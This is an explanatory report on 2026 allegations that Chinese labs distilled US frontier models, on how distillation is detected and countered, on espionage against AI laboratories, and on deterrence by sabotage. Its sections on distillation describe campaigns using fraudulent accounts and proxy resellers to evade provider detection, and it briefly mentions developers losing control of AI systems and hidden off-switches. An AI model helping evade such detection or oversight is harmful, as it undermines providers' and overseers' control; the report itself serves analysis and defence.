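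The developer first writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing software bugs, and sends them to the teacher through the ordinary paid service. It collects the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if available, and throws out the bad ones. For mathematics and code, a program can do much of this filtering. The developer then trains the student to produce the remaining answers when given the same prompts.

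AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it freely.

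The teacher model can also score the student's answers, and the student learns from the scores by trial and error. This takes more computing on the student's side than copying the teacher's answers does.

Distillation differs from stealing a model's parameters because a thief can run the original model, while a distiller has only samples of its behavior and must train a student model on them. Those samples are one kind of *synthetic data*, the general name for training material that models write. Laboratories routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

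*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, separates disputed distillation from ordinary distillation by whether the copied model's developer permits it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, while many open-weight developers allow it. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, a Western model whose developer could lawfully learn from Moonshot's Kimi. Some of the ability in Western models may therefore also come from distillation.

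### The 2026 allegations

OpenAI told a US House committee on February 12 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically (The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*).

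Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). On June 10 it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of running a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5 (Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

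| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

All these counts come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company has verified them. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports export controls. It argues that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as proof that the controls have failed. On the other hand, the counts cover only what Anthropic noticed on its own service.

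In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named those four companies plus StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They said the companies had extracted "billions of tokens", which could mean a few billion or hundreds of billions.

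Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September, so neither could have helped train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Until they explain, the list is poor evidence about where the original R1 got its abilities.

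The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) dates Moonshot's announcement of K3 to July 16. Five weeks is long enough to collect answers and use them in the last stages of training, but pre-training a model of K3's size would normally have started much earlier. If the allegation is true, the Fable 5 data probably improved K3's later training but contributed little to its pre-training.

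Chinese researchers' own publications are better evidence that the practice is common, because people have little reason to invent this about their own work. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. A team from Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used GPT-4o to help train a small model to coordinate AI agents. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found military researchers training systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)). But admissions about small research models don't show how a company trained its flagship.

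### Signs in the accounts

The company that runs the teacher model has the most direct evidence of distillation because it records which accounts sent which prompts. Anthropic looked for many similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill, and for accounts that shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. It then used IP addresses and other request data to link the accounts to laboratories and, in DeepSeek's case, to specific researchers.

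An account used for distillation may look normal on its own. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Resellers make distillation harder to detect. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. SCSP notes that using such a service doesn't prove that a customer is distilling.

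The records also can't show what the customer did with the answers. According to the three security agencies, MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, for its own software development as well as for distillation. A count of exchanges may include both. MiniMax's behavior during the campaign is stronger evidence of its purpose. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. Anthropic later matched the campaign's timing to MiniMax's public product plans.

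The US government can ask American companies for these records. The Chinese government would have a harder time investigating distillation of Chinese models, because developers who download an open-weight model can query it privately as often as they like.

### Resemblance between models

Outsiders without account records can compare the models' writing. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a grammatical profile of each possible teacher by tagging every word in its answers with a part of speech and counting sequences of three to five tags. They then checked whether a suspected student was closer to one teacher's profile than other models typically were.

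The method identified DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher of all twelve public models tested, which various groups had built by further training R1's students. It did so on both mathematics and conversation prompts, and correctly ruled out R1 as the teacher of the two Qwen models from before the distillation. An older method that also used grammatical patterns identified R1 as the teacher of nine of the twelve on mathematics prompts and only one on conversation prompts.

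In a more controlled test, Jang and colleagues trained 19 small student models on mathematics and 19 on conversation. The method identified the teachers of 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, the method named no other model, but zero false matches in 19 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. If the method identifies the teachers of 87% of students and wrongly flags 15% of other models, a match has a likelihood ratio of about 6. If it wrongly flagged only 1%, the ratio would be 87.

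A match is weaker evidence if the list of candidates is poor. The method has trouble telling apart related models from the same company, or models that learned from each other. Two models could also resemble each other because both learned from AI-written text on the public web. Later training can erase the traces, so Jang and colleagues warn that "non-detection does not establish non-use". A company that expected an investigation could also rewrite the teacher's answers before training on them.

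A provider can get stronger evidence by planting a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but a program can detect. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained a student model on a watermarked model's continuations of 40,000 passages. The detector flagged about 80% of the student's texts, compared with 1.4% of texts from students of an unmarked model. One flagged text therefore has a likelihood ratio of nearly 60, and an investigator can collect hundreds. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) presents a mark that students pick up more reliably, even if the provider doesn't know how the student is built.

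The provider must add a watermark before anyone collects the data, so watermarks can't settle the arguments about R1 or Kimi K3 unless the alleged teacher models already had them in their outputs. Providers can also make their answers less useful for training. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) rewrote a teacher model's reasoning so that student models learned much less from it, while the answers stayed correct. The security agencies recommend altering responses to suspected distillers, but also say Chinese companies test the answers they collect for such countermeasures.

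### How much ability transfers

In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from three commercial models.

| Training of the student | School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini's solutions | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude's solutions | 53.6% | 16.3% |
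| GPT's solutions | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The student improved enormously on the easy problems but only slightly on the hard ones. Much of the gain on easy problems may have come from learning to write out its working before answering. Summaries of the teacher's reasoning also helped, though less than the full reasoning, so a company that hides its model's full reasoning will slow distillation but not stop it.

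Larger students retain much more. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 with several Qwen models that learned from it.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

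The smallest student reached 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Its GPQA score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. An observer who saw only the MATH results would think the student had kept almost all of R1's ability.

This training can be very cheap. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of data. One pass through that much text with a 32-billion-parameter student takes about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, by the formula used earlier for training compute. Eight H100s could finish this in three days at 40% of their peak speed. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the teacher's answers would cost $60,000. Someone still has to pre-train the student, but in this case Alibaba had already done so and published the model.

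A frontier developer would want more data. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $1.5 million at the same price. Training on 100 billion tokens would add very little to a chip count, since Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on 35 trillion, and 100 billion is only 0.3% of that.

The savings are smaller for broad ability than for a single test. Olmo 3, an open model that relied partly on distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Because its developers also made other improvements, Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. Distilled models often do worse at recalling facts. They also usually need their own large-scale trial and error, which takes chips, to reason well in many settings. This partly supports Anthropic's argument that large-scale distillation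 still depends on advanced hardware.

### How much of the gap it explains

At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US officials warned Chinese regulators that some of this collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by AsiaOne. In the same report, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

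The timing fits the second view better. SCSP, reading values from an Epoch AI chart, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly 26 points on a combined index in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. The three security agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". Given those dates, most of the narrowing happened before the known campaigns or just as they began, and the gap widened while they were under way. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened more without distillation. SCSP warns that convergence doesn't establish what caused it.

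The gain from distillation probably also differs between companies. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have a negligible effect on its V4 model, but that Moonshot and MiniMax used Claude much more broadly. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's seem to have been, they came to about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what Epoch AI thinks it takes to distill R1. DeepSeek may have collected far more from OpenAI. In the similarly named newsletter Interconnect, a writer who visited most of China's leading laboratories objects to treating the conduct of three of them as representative of the whole country. AsiaOne found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, particularly in manufacturing, but don't instruct companies to distill American models.

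### Separating borrowed ability from a laboratory's own

An observer can split the efficiency term in the formula for effective compute into two parts:

$$e = e_{\text{own}} \times e_{\text{borrowed}}$$

Suppose a laboratory matches a reference developer's model with a sixth of the compute, and distillation saved it a factor of 3. Its own methods are then only twice as efficient as the developer's. The full factor of 6 explains the model it has now. The observer should use the factor of 2 for a skill that no available teacher model has, or for a period when the laboratory has no access to a teacher model.

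Benchmark scores may also exaggerate what a distilled model can do. In April 2026, a White House memo argued that such models match the originals only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. In Moonshot's own published results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. A distilled model can beat a teacher model on some tests if it has several teachers or learns a good deal by trial and error.

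Newer versions of a familiar exam provide a partial check, since a model that has only learned to imitate good answers should do worse on questions it hasn't seen. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* compares scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME. In one group's tests, Chinese models' scores fell by 19.4% and Western models' by 15.6%. In another group's tests, they fell by 11.2% and 10.8%. The paper also reports a third set of results with a clearer difference, which it treats as more reliable because the other two sets included many weak models. Even a clear difference could come from tuning for benchmarks rather than distillation.

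### If access is cut off

If Chinese laboratories depend on American models, cutting off access should slow them down. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests that new outputs from the best available model are valuable for distillation. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. American companies could also limit their strongest models to selected customers, leaving distillers with older ones.

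*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by contrast, accepts that a frontier model's outputs are a fast way to give a new model basic reasoning skills, but argues that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing access to them wouldn't hamper the laboratories much. A laboratory would also keep the answers it had already collected and the models it had trained on them. It could use its own best model, or an open-weight model from another Chinese company, as the next teacher.

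The slowdown from losing distillation depends on how much distillation improves training efficiency. If effective compute at the frontier grows 13.8-fold a year, losing a threefold efficiency gain would eventually add about five months to a laboratory's lag, and losing a 1.5-fold gain would add less than two. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, so even the larger loss would leave a laboratory about a year behind. The lag would grow gradually as new models came out, because existing models would work as well as before.

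Nobody has cleanly tested how much capability distillation adds, because nobody has managed to shut the distillers out. Anthropic announced stronger defenses in February 2026, and the campaign it attributes to Alibaba, the largest it knew of, began two months later. If access does become much harder in 2027, an observer could check whether Chinese models fall behind most in coding and tool use, the skills that the alleged campaigns targeted. A general slowdown would be harder to interpret, because the November rule on renting chips abroad could also cause one.

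## Espionage against AI laboratories and the risk of escalation

A laboratory's staff know much of what outsiders struggle to estimate, including how much of a model's ability came from distillation. A government that has lost access to its rival's program can try to get this knowledge by spying. Espionage could greatly improve its estimates, but the rival may mistake it for the first stage of an attack.

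### What only insiders know

Four questions about a rival's program are especially hard to answer from outside.

| Question | Outside evidence | What an insider may know |
|---|---|---|
| How capable are its unreleased models? | Test scores of released models | Internal test results, and how long the laboratory holds models back |
| How efficient are its methods? | A rough inference from compute and scores | The methods themselves, including experiments that failed |
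| What does it plan to do? | Construction, hiring and chip orders | Schedules, budgets and instructions from the government |
| What has gone wrong? | Incidents the laboratory chooses to disclose | Safety problems it has kept quiet |

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who used to work for the CIA, gives similar examples in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He thinks intelligence agencies should want to know about incidents in which developers lost control of an AI system. He also thinks only human sources can reveal some secrets, such as foreign leaders' intentions or an "off-switch" that developers have hidden from the AI system it is meant to stop.

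Inside information about a rival's methods could improve an observer's estimate more than a perfect chip count. In the earlier example, knowing the rival's compute exactly reduced the observer's error from 6.4 months to 5.0, while knowing its efficiency within a factor of 1.5 instead of 3 would have reduced the error to 4.4.

Espionage is still a poor substitute for joint testing. When two governments test a model together, each sees the result and knows that the other has seen it. A stolen test report informs only one side, which can't show it to anyone without risking its source. The report may also be out of date, or the rival may have planted it.

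### Spying, theft and preparation for sabotage

A government that breaks into a laboratory may want to learn about the program, steal its models or methods, or prepare to sabotage it. The harm differs in each case. A thief who copies a model can run it at once, but the owner's copy still works. Sabotage may set the owner's training back by months, though it gives the attacker nothing to use.

In AI, learning about a rival's work is unusually close to stealing it. A few pages describing a new training method might be enough for a good laboratory to copy it, whereas a spy couldn't build a missile just from knowing its range. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state that spies on a rival to follow its progress may use what it finds to speed up its own program. Even if it doesn't, the rival has good reason to suspect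 that it will.

### Why a victim may assume the worst

Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, explains how spying could lead to a conflict that neither side wants. Ben Buchanan adapts an old idea from international relations, the *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another. His argument has five steps:

1. An attacker who wants to damage a particular network must study it from inside first. States therefore break in long before they would need to attack, even if they only want the option.
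2. States also break in to defend themselves. The US National Security Agency, for example, got into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned whom they planned to target next.
3. Access that a state gained for spying could later help it do damage.
4. A victim that finds an intruder can't easily tell what the intruder wants.
5. A victim that fears an attack may retaliate or strike first.

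*The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (Kello, 2017) describes an American operation that fits the first step. Early in the Obama administration, US hackers got into Iran's financial, transport and air defense systems in case talks about its nuclear program failed. Washington was trying to avoid a war, but an Iranian official who discovered the intrusion could easily have concluded that one was coming.

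In Buchanan's view, how readily a victim assumes the worst about an intrusion depends on how much it trusts the intruder's government, how important the network is, and how threatening it considers intrusions in general. Two governments that have stopped talking would have little trust in each other, and a frontier laboratory's network would be very important to its country.

If spies and saboteurs need the same access, finding an intruder does little to show which one it is, so the victim's estimate of the probability of sabotage depends almost entirely on what it believed before. The victim might respond forcefully even if it thinks sabotage is unlikely. If ignoring real sabotage would do nine times as much harm as overreacting to a spy, the victim should respond as if to sabotage whenever the probability exceeds 10%. If it would do 99 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1%. A government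 that expects AI to decide who dominates the world could therefore overreact to ordinary spying.

*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as risks to critical infrastructure. He didn't allege that anyone had used them against China.

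### Why spying may not escalate

The political scientist Jon Lindsay disputes Buchanan's conclusion in a collection of reviews by Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018), *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6*. He points out that states hit by serious hacking have usually done nothing, imposed sanctions or responded covertly with restraint. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider studied, American officials and officers avoided cyberattacks early in a crisis because they considered such attacks too provocative, and later preferred conventional weapons because they thought those were more effective.

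Lindsay also thinks intruders have a good reason to keep spying instead of causing damage, because a failed act of sabotage reveals how they got in and ends the spying too.

During the Cold War, he argues, espionage was costly but taught each side what the other cared about and where it would resist. When the Soviets detected American efforts to track their nuclear forces, they learned more about their own weaknesses. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban Missile Crisis without starting a war.

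Spying can also directly reassure the state that does it. An agency that has seen a rival's internal plans may learn that a frightening new data center is for a chatbot, when it might otherwise have prepared for something much worse.

The historical record is good evidence that ordinary hacking rarely leads to war. It is weaker evidence about an intrusion into a laboratory that both governments believe is close to a decisive breakthrough, because few comparable crises have occurred. Lindsay acknowledges that Buchanan's most dangerous scenario involves only the most vital systems in the most unstable crises. Nina Kollars, another reviewer, adds that victims often can't tell how closely a hacker is connected to a government. That might make them slower to retaliate, but it could also lead them to blame the wrong state.

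### What treaties protected

Satellites cause less confusion about intentions than cyber espionage does. As Kello explains, a satellite can watch an enemy's troops from a distance, but a government can assess a rival's cyber weapons only by getting deep inside its networks. A satellite photograph may help someone aim a missile, but taking it doesn't give anyone access to the target.

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification, which included satellites, or use deliberate concealment to impede verification. The promises covered only methods of checking those agreements that were consistent with international law, so they did not protect spies in missile factories.

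The United States and China have no agreement against interfering with each other's monitoring of AI programs. They could sign one that protected satellites photographing data centers. Protecting hackers in the same way would be much harder, because a laboratory that promised not to interfere with foreign intruders couldn't secure its own network.

### Cases up to December 2026

The best-documented case of theft from an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. While still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a Chinese company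 that proposed to train large models.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because he found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding intended to give it the secrets (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

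The theft convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000.

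The case is therefore good evidence that one employee can copy a laboratory's methods for a year, but not that the Chinese government was behind the copying. The files could still matter for estimates of China's compute, because better software for running large clusters would raise their utilization.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdurahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had joined OpenAI in 2025, on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room (Forlini (2026), *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes the Washington Post as reporting that he faced no charge of foreign espionage. The US government had not said whether he was acting alone. Later that month the FBI was considering economic espionage charges, amid concerns that he meant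 to offer company secrets to Saudi Arabia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*.

Spies also approach people outside the laboratories. Hackers linked to China posed as former US officials and an Anthropic employee to contact American AI policy researchers, then tried to steal access to their cloud accounts. The security company Proofpoint identified the campaign, according to *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so.

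None of these cases establishes that a government has stolen a frontier model. But they are a poor guide to how often such thefts happen, because victims may not notice a successful theft, and those who do may keep quiet. The cases all involve American targets, so they provide almost no evidence about American spying on Chinese laboratories.

### How secure the laboratories are

In 2025, experts thought American laboratories were badly protected against foreign governments. That August, Arnold called the laboratories' security "shockingly lax". He thought Chinese laboratories were probably much harder to infiltrate, partly because China places fewer limits on domestic surveillance.

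AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a five-level security scale that RAND researchers developed. The lowest level protects against amateur hackers. The highest would protect against the best state agencies, which can put more than 1,000 people on an operation and continue it for years. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in April 2025 that nobody had a way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure outsiders couldn't extract its parameters.

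Those assessments are more than a year old and may be out of date, because the companies have taken precautions. Constantin, summarizing a November 2026 report by the Financial Times, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to watch for threats among its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. These steps show that the companies take espionage seriously, but they don't establish whether a state could still get in.

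Many companies also have little control over who else uses the buildings where their chips run. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the world's public data centers, which hold roughly a fifth of global computing capacity, have multiple tenants. American and Chinese companies may rent neighboring racks, and landlords rarely tell tenants who their neighbors are. The US Commerce Department drafted limits on Chinese equipment in American data centers, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026.

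### Deterrence that depends on visibility

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make an influential proposal that would use espionage to help prevent a dangerous AI race. They start from the possibility of *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state, and losing control of it would endanger everyone. The authors expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to build it before the attempt could succeed, and they think the prospect of sabotage would make states less likely to try. They call this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM.

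The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack, so each side needs to know roughly how far the other has got.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with spying, followed by theft of models and covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers, and wider conflict. They want rivals to discuss the ladder openly to avoid misunderstandings. Such discussion would help victims predict what might follow an intrusion, but it wouldn't help them determine whether the intruder was spying or preparing sabotage.

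They also propose building data centers far from cities and using the threat of sabotage to get rivals to agree to inspections. AI systems might eventually inspect a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing its secrets.

Arnold mainly objects that governments would often misjudge each other's progress. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was racing ahead, and attack for no good reason. Washington might also miss a new algorithm and fail to act. He cites DeepSeek's R1, which senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said had surprised them.

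A government that is unsure how close a rival is to superintelligence can't easily avoid both attacking too early and failing to act in time. Suppose it will sabotage any project that it thinks is within six months of superintelligence, and its estimates can be wrong by up to six months either way, with every error equally likely. It would have a 25% chance of attacking a project that was really nine months away, and the same chance of failing to attack one that was three months away. If it waited until its estimate fell to three months, it would never attack the first project too early, but it would have a 50% chance of failing to attack the second. Better information would reduce both risks. If its errors were at most four months and it kept the six-month threshold, the chance of each mistake would fall to 12.5%.

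*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to Arnold and several other critics, including Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

| Critics | Objection | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold | Poor visibility could lead to mistaken attacks | Any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM |
| Rehman and colleagues at RAND | Stopping costs a state about as much as having its project disabled, so the threat may not deter it | Sabotage and threats would still slow the project and show how determined the state is |
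| Abecassis | Self-improving AI could advance in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond | Most projections say months to years |
| Wildeford and Delaney | Identifying the attacker and retaliating reliably would be harder than with nuclear weapons | MAIM doesn't depend on either |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race. But a government that has already prepared sabotage can act on a false alarm more quickly, and its preparations might alarm the rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that deterrence and a race each make escalation more likely.

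Their reply about timing is only partly convincing. Rivals would probably have time to notice if AI took several years to improve itself to superintelligence, but if it took three months, an observer whose estimates could be off by six months might not be sure until it was over.

Proponents of deterrence by sabotage consider fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors, the most important warning sign and would treat it as grounds for sabotage. Outsiders can't tell it apart from ordinary experiments, so a government would need inspectors or spies to detect it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections, but Arnold expects it to push them towards more secrecy and disinformation.

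Other proposals rely less on judging exactly when to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making America's AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. A state that could withstand sabotage would have less reason to panic over an intruder. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, would see heavy protection for a huge AI project as a sign that its owner was seeking a monopoly.

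### Human sources in an age of AI

AI makes human sources harder to use. Mulligan explains that security services used to need many people to watch a suspected spy and search records. AI can now search camera footage and intercepted audio automatically, and recognize faces and unusual behavior. But even a powerful system can't investigate every innocent act that resembles spying. China also limits foreign travel by AI researchers, which makes it harder for foreign agencies to meet them.

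Another problem is that people who want money but have no secrets can use a language model to invent plausible reports, documents and photographs. Suppose 80% of genuine sources can give a detailed and consistent account of a laboratory's work, and 10% of fabricators can. Genuine sources are then 8 times as likely as fabricators to give such an account, a likelihood ratio of 8. If AI lets 60% of fabricators do it, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and the account is very weak evidence that the source is genuine.

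Even so, Mulligan thinks human sources will become more valuable. AI is making satellite analysis and other technical methods cheap enough for many countries to use, so these methods will give any one country less of an advantage. Governments can also use AI to create fake communications for eavesdroppers to intercept. In one of his examples, a state generates ten convincing fake phone calls for every real one that matters. Someone inside the government might know which calls were real, even without knowing what the callers said.

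Mulligan, a former CIA officer, makes the case for human intelligence in the CIA's own journal, using arguments rather than measurements. His case is strongest when an agency can check a source's account against evidence the source couldn't have invented. For example, if an informant describes a secret 200-megawatt cluster, the agency can use satellite images to look for the large power supply it would need.

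## Combining partial evidence into one estimate

An agency can check an informant's story against a satellite image because the two come from different sources. Analysts need the same kind of check when they estimate a country's total computing power by adding up several uncertain counts. China's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 is a good example because researchers have estimated every part of it and the Chinese government publishes its own totals.

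### China's chips at the end of 2025

The quickest estimate adds two Epoch AI figures, about 1.2 million H100e bought legally or made in China and 660,000 smuggled. The total is about 1.9 million, of which roughly a third was smuggled.

That total probably leaves some chips out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says its figures for China cover only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria also counted about 204,000 H100e of chips from nine smaller Chinese suppliers, including Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. The table combines Zakaria's figures for legal and Chinese chips with Epoch AI's for smuggled ones.

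| Origin of the chips | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 H100e | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Huawei and nine smaller Chinese suppliers | 904,000 H100e | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggled | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Total | 2.0 million H100e | about 1.5 to 3.0 million |

The interval for the total depends on how the three errors are related. If they are independent, a reasonable shortcut is to square the distance from each central estimate to the end of its interval, add the squares and take the root. For the low end, in thousands of H100e, this gives

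$$\sqrt{65^2 + 344^2 + 370^2} \approx 509$$

which puts the bottom of the range at about 1.5 million. The same calculation puts the top at about 3.0 million. If all three errors ran in the same direction, the range would be 1.2 to 3.3 million. Smuggling accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty at the top, so a better count of Huawei's chips would do little to rule out a very large total.

Zakaria also estimated that Chinese companies rent about 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Adding those chips raises the compute available to Chinese companies to about 3.0 million H100e. The rental estimate is the weakest part of the count because it relies on guessed ranges for known projects in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, plus a multiplier for projects nobody has found. Zakaria asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms,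 and none would say.

Zakaria's own total, which uses a lower figure for smuggling, is 2.8 million, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The lower bound is the sum of his four low figures, and the upper bound is the sum of his four high ones. If the errors in the four figures were independent, the interval would be about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

### Counting the same chip twice

Adding estimates from different sources can easily count some chips twice. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data on April 30, 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Anyone who downloads the newer data and adds another 660,000 for smuggling would get about 2.5 million H100e instead of 1.9 million. The mistake would be understandable, because the explanatory text of Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* still says the figures exclude smuggling.

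Epoch AI had made a similar mistake. Until April 15, it did not subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its category for other owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. The corrected total agrees with Epoch AI's separate count of chips sold. Comparing two totals like this is an easy way to catch double counting.

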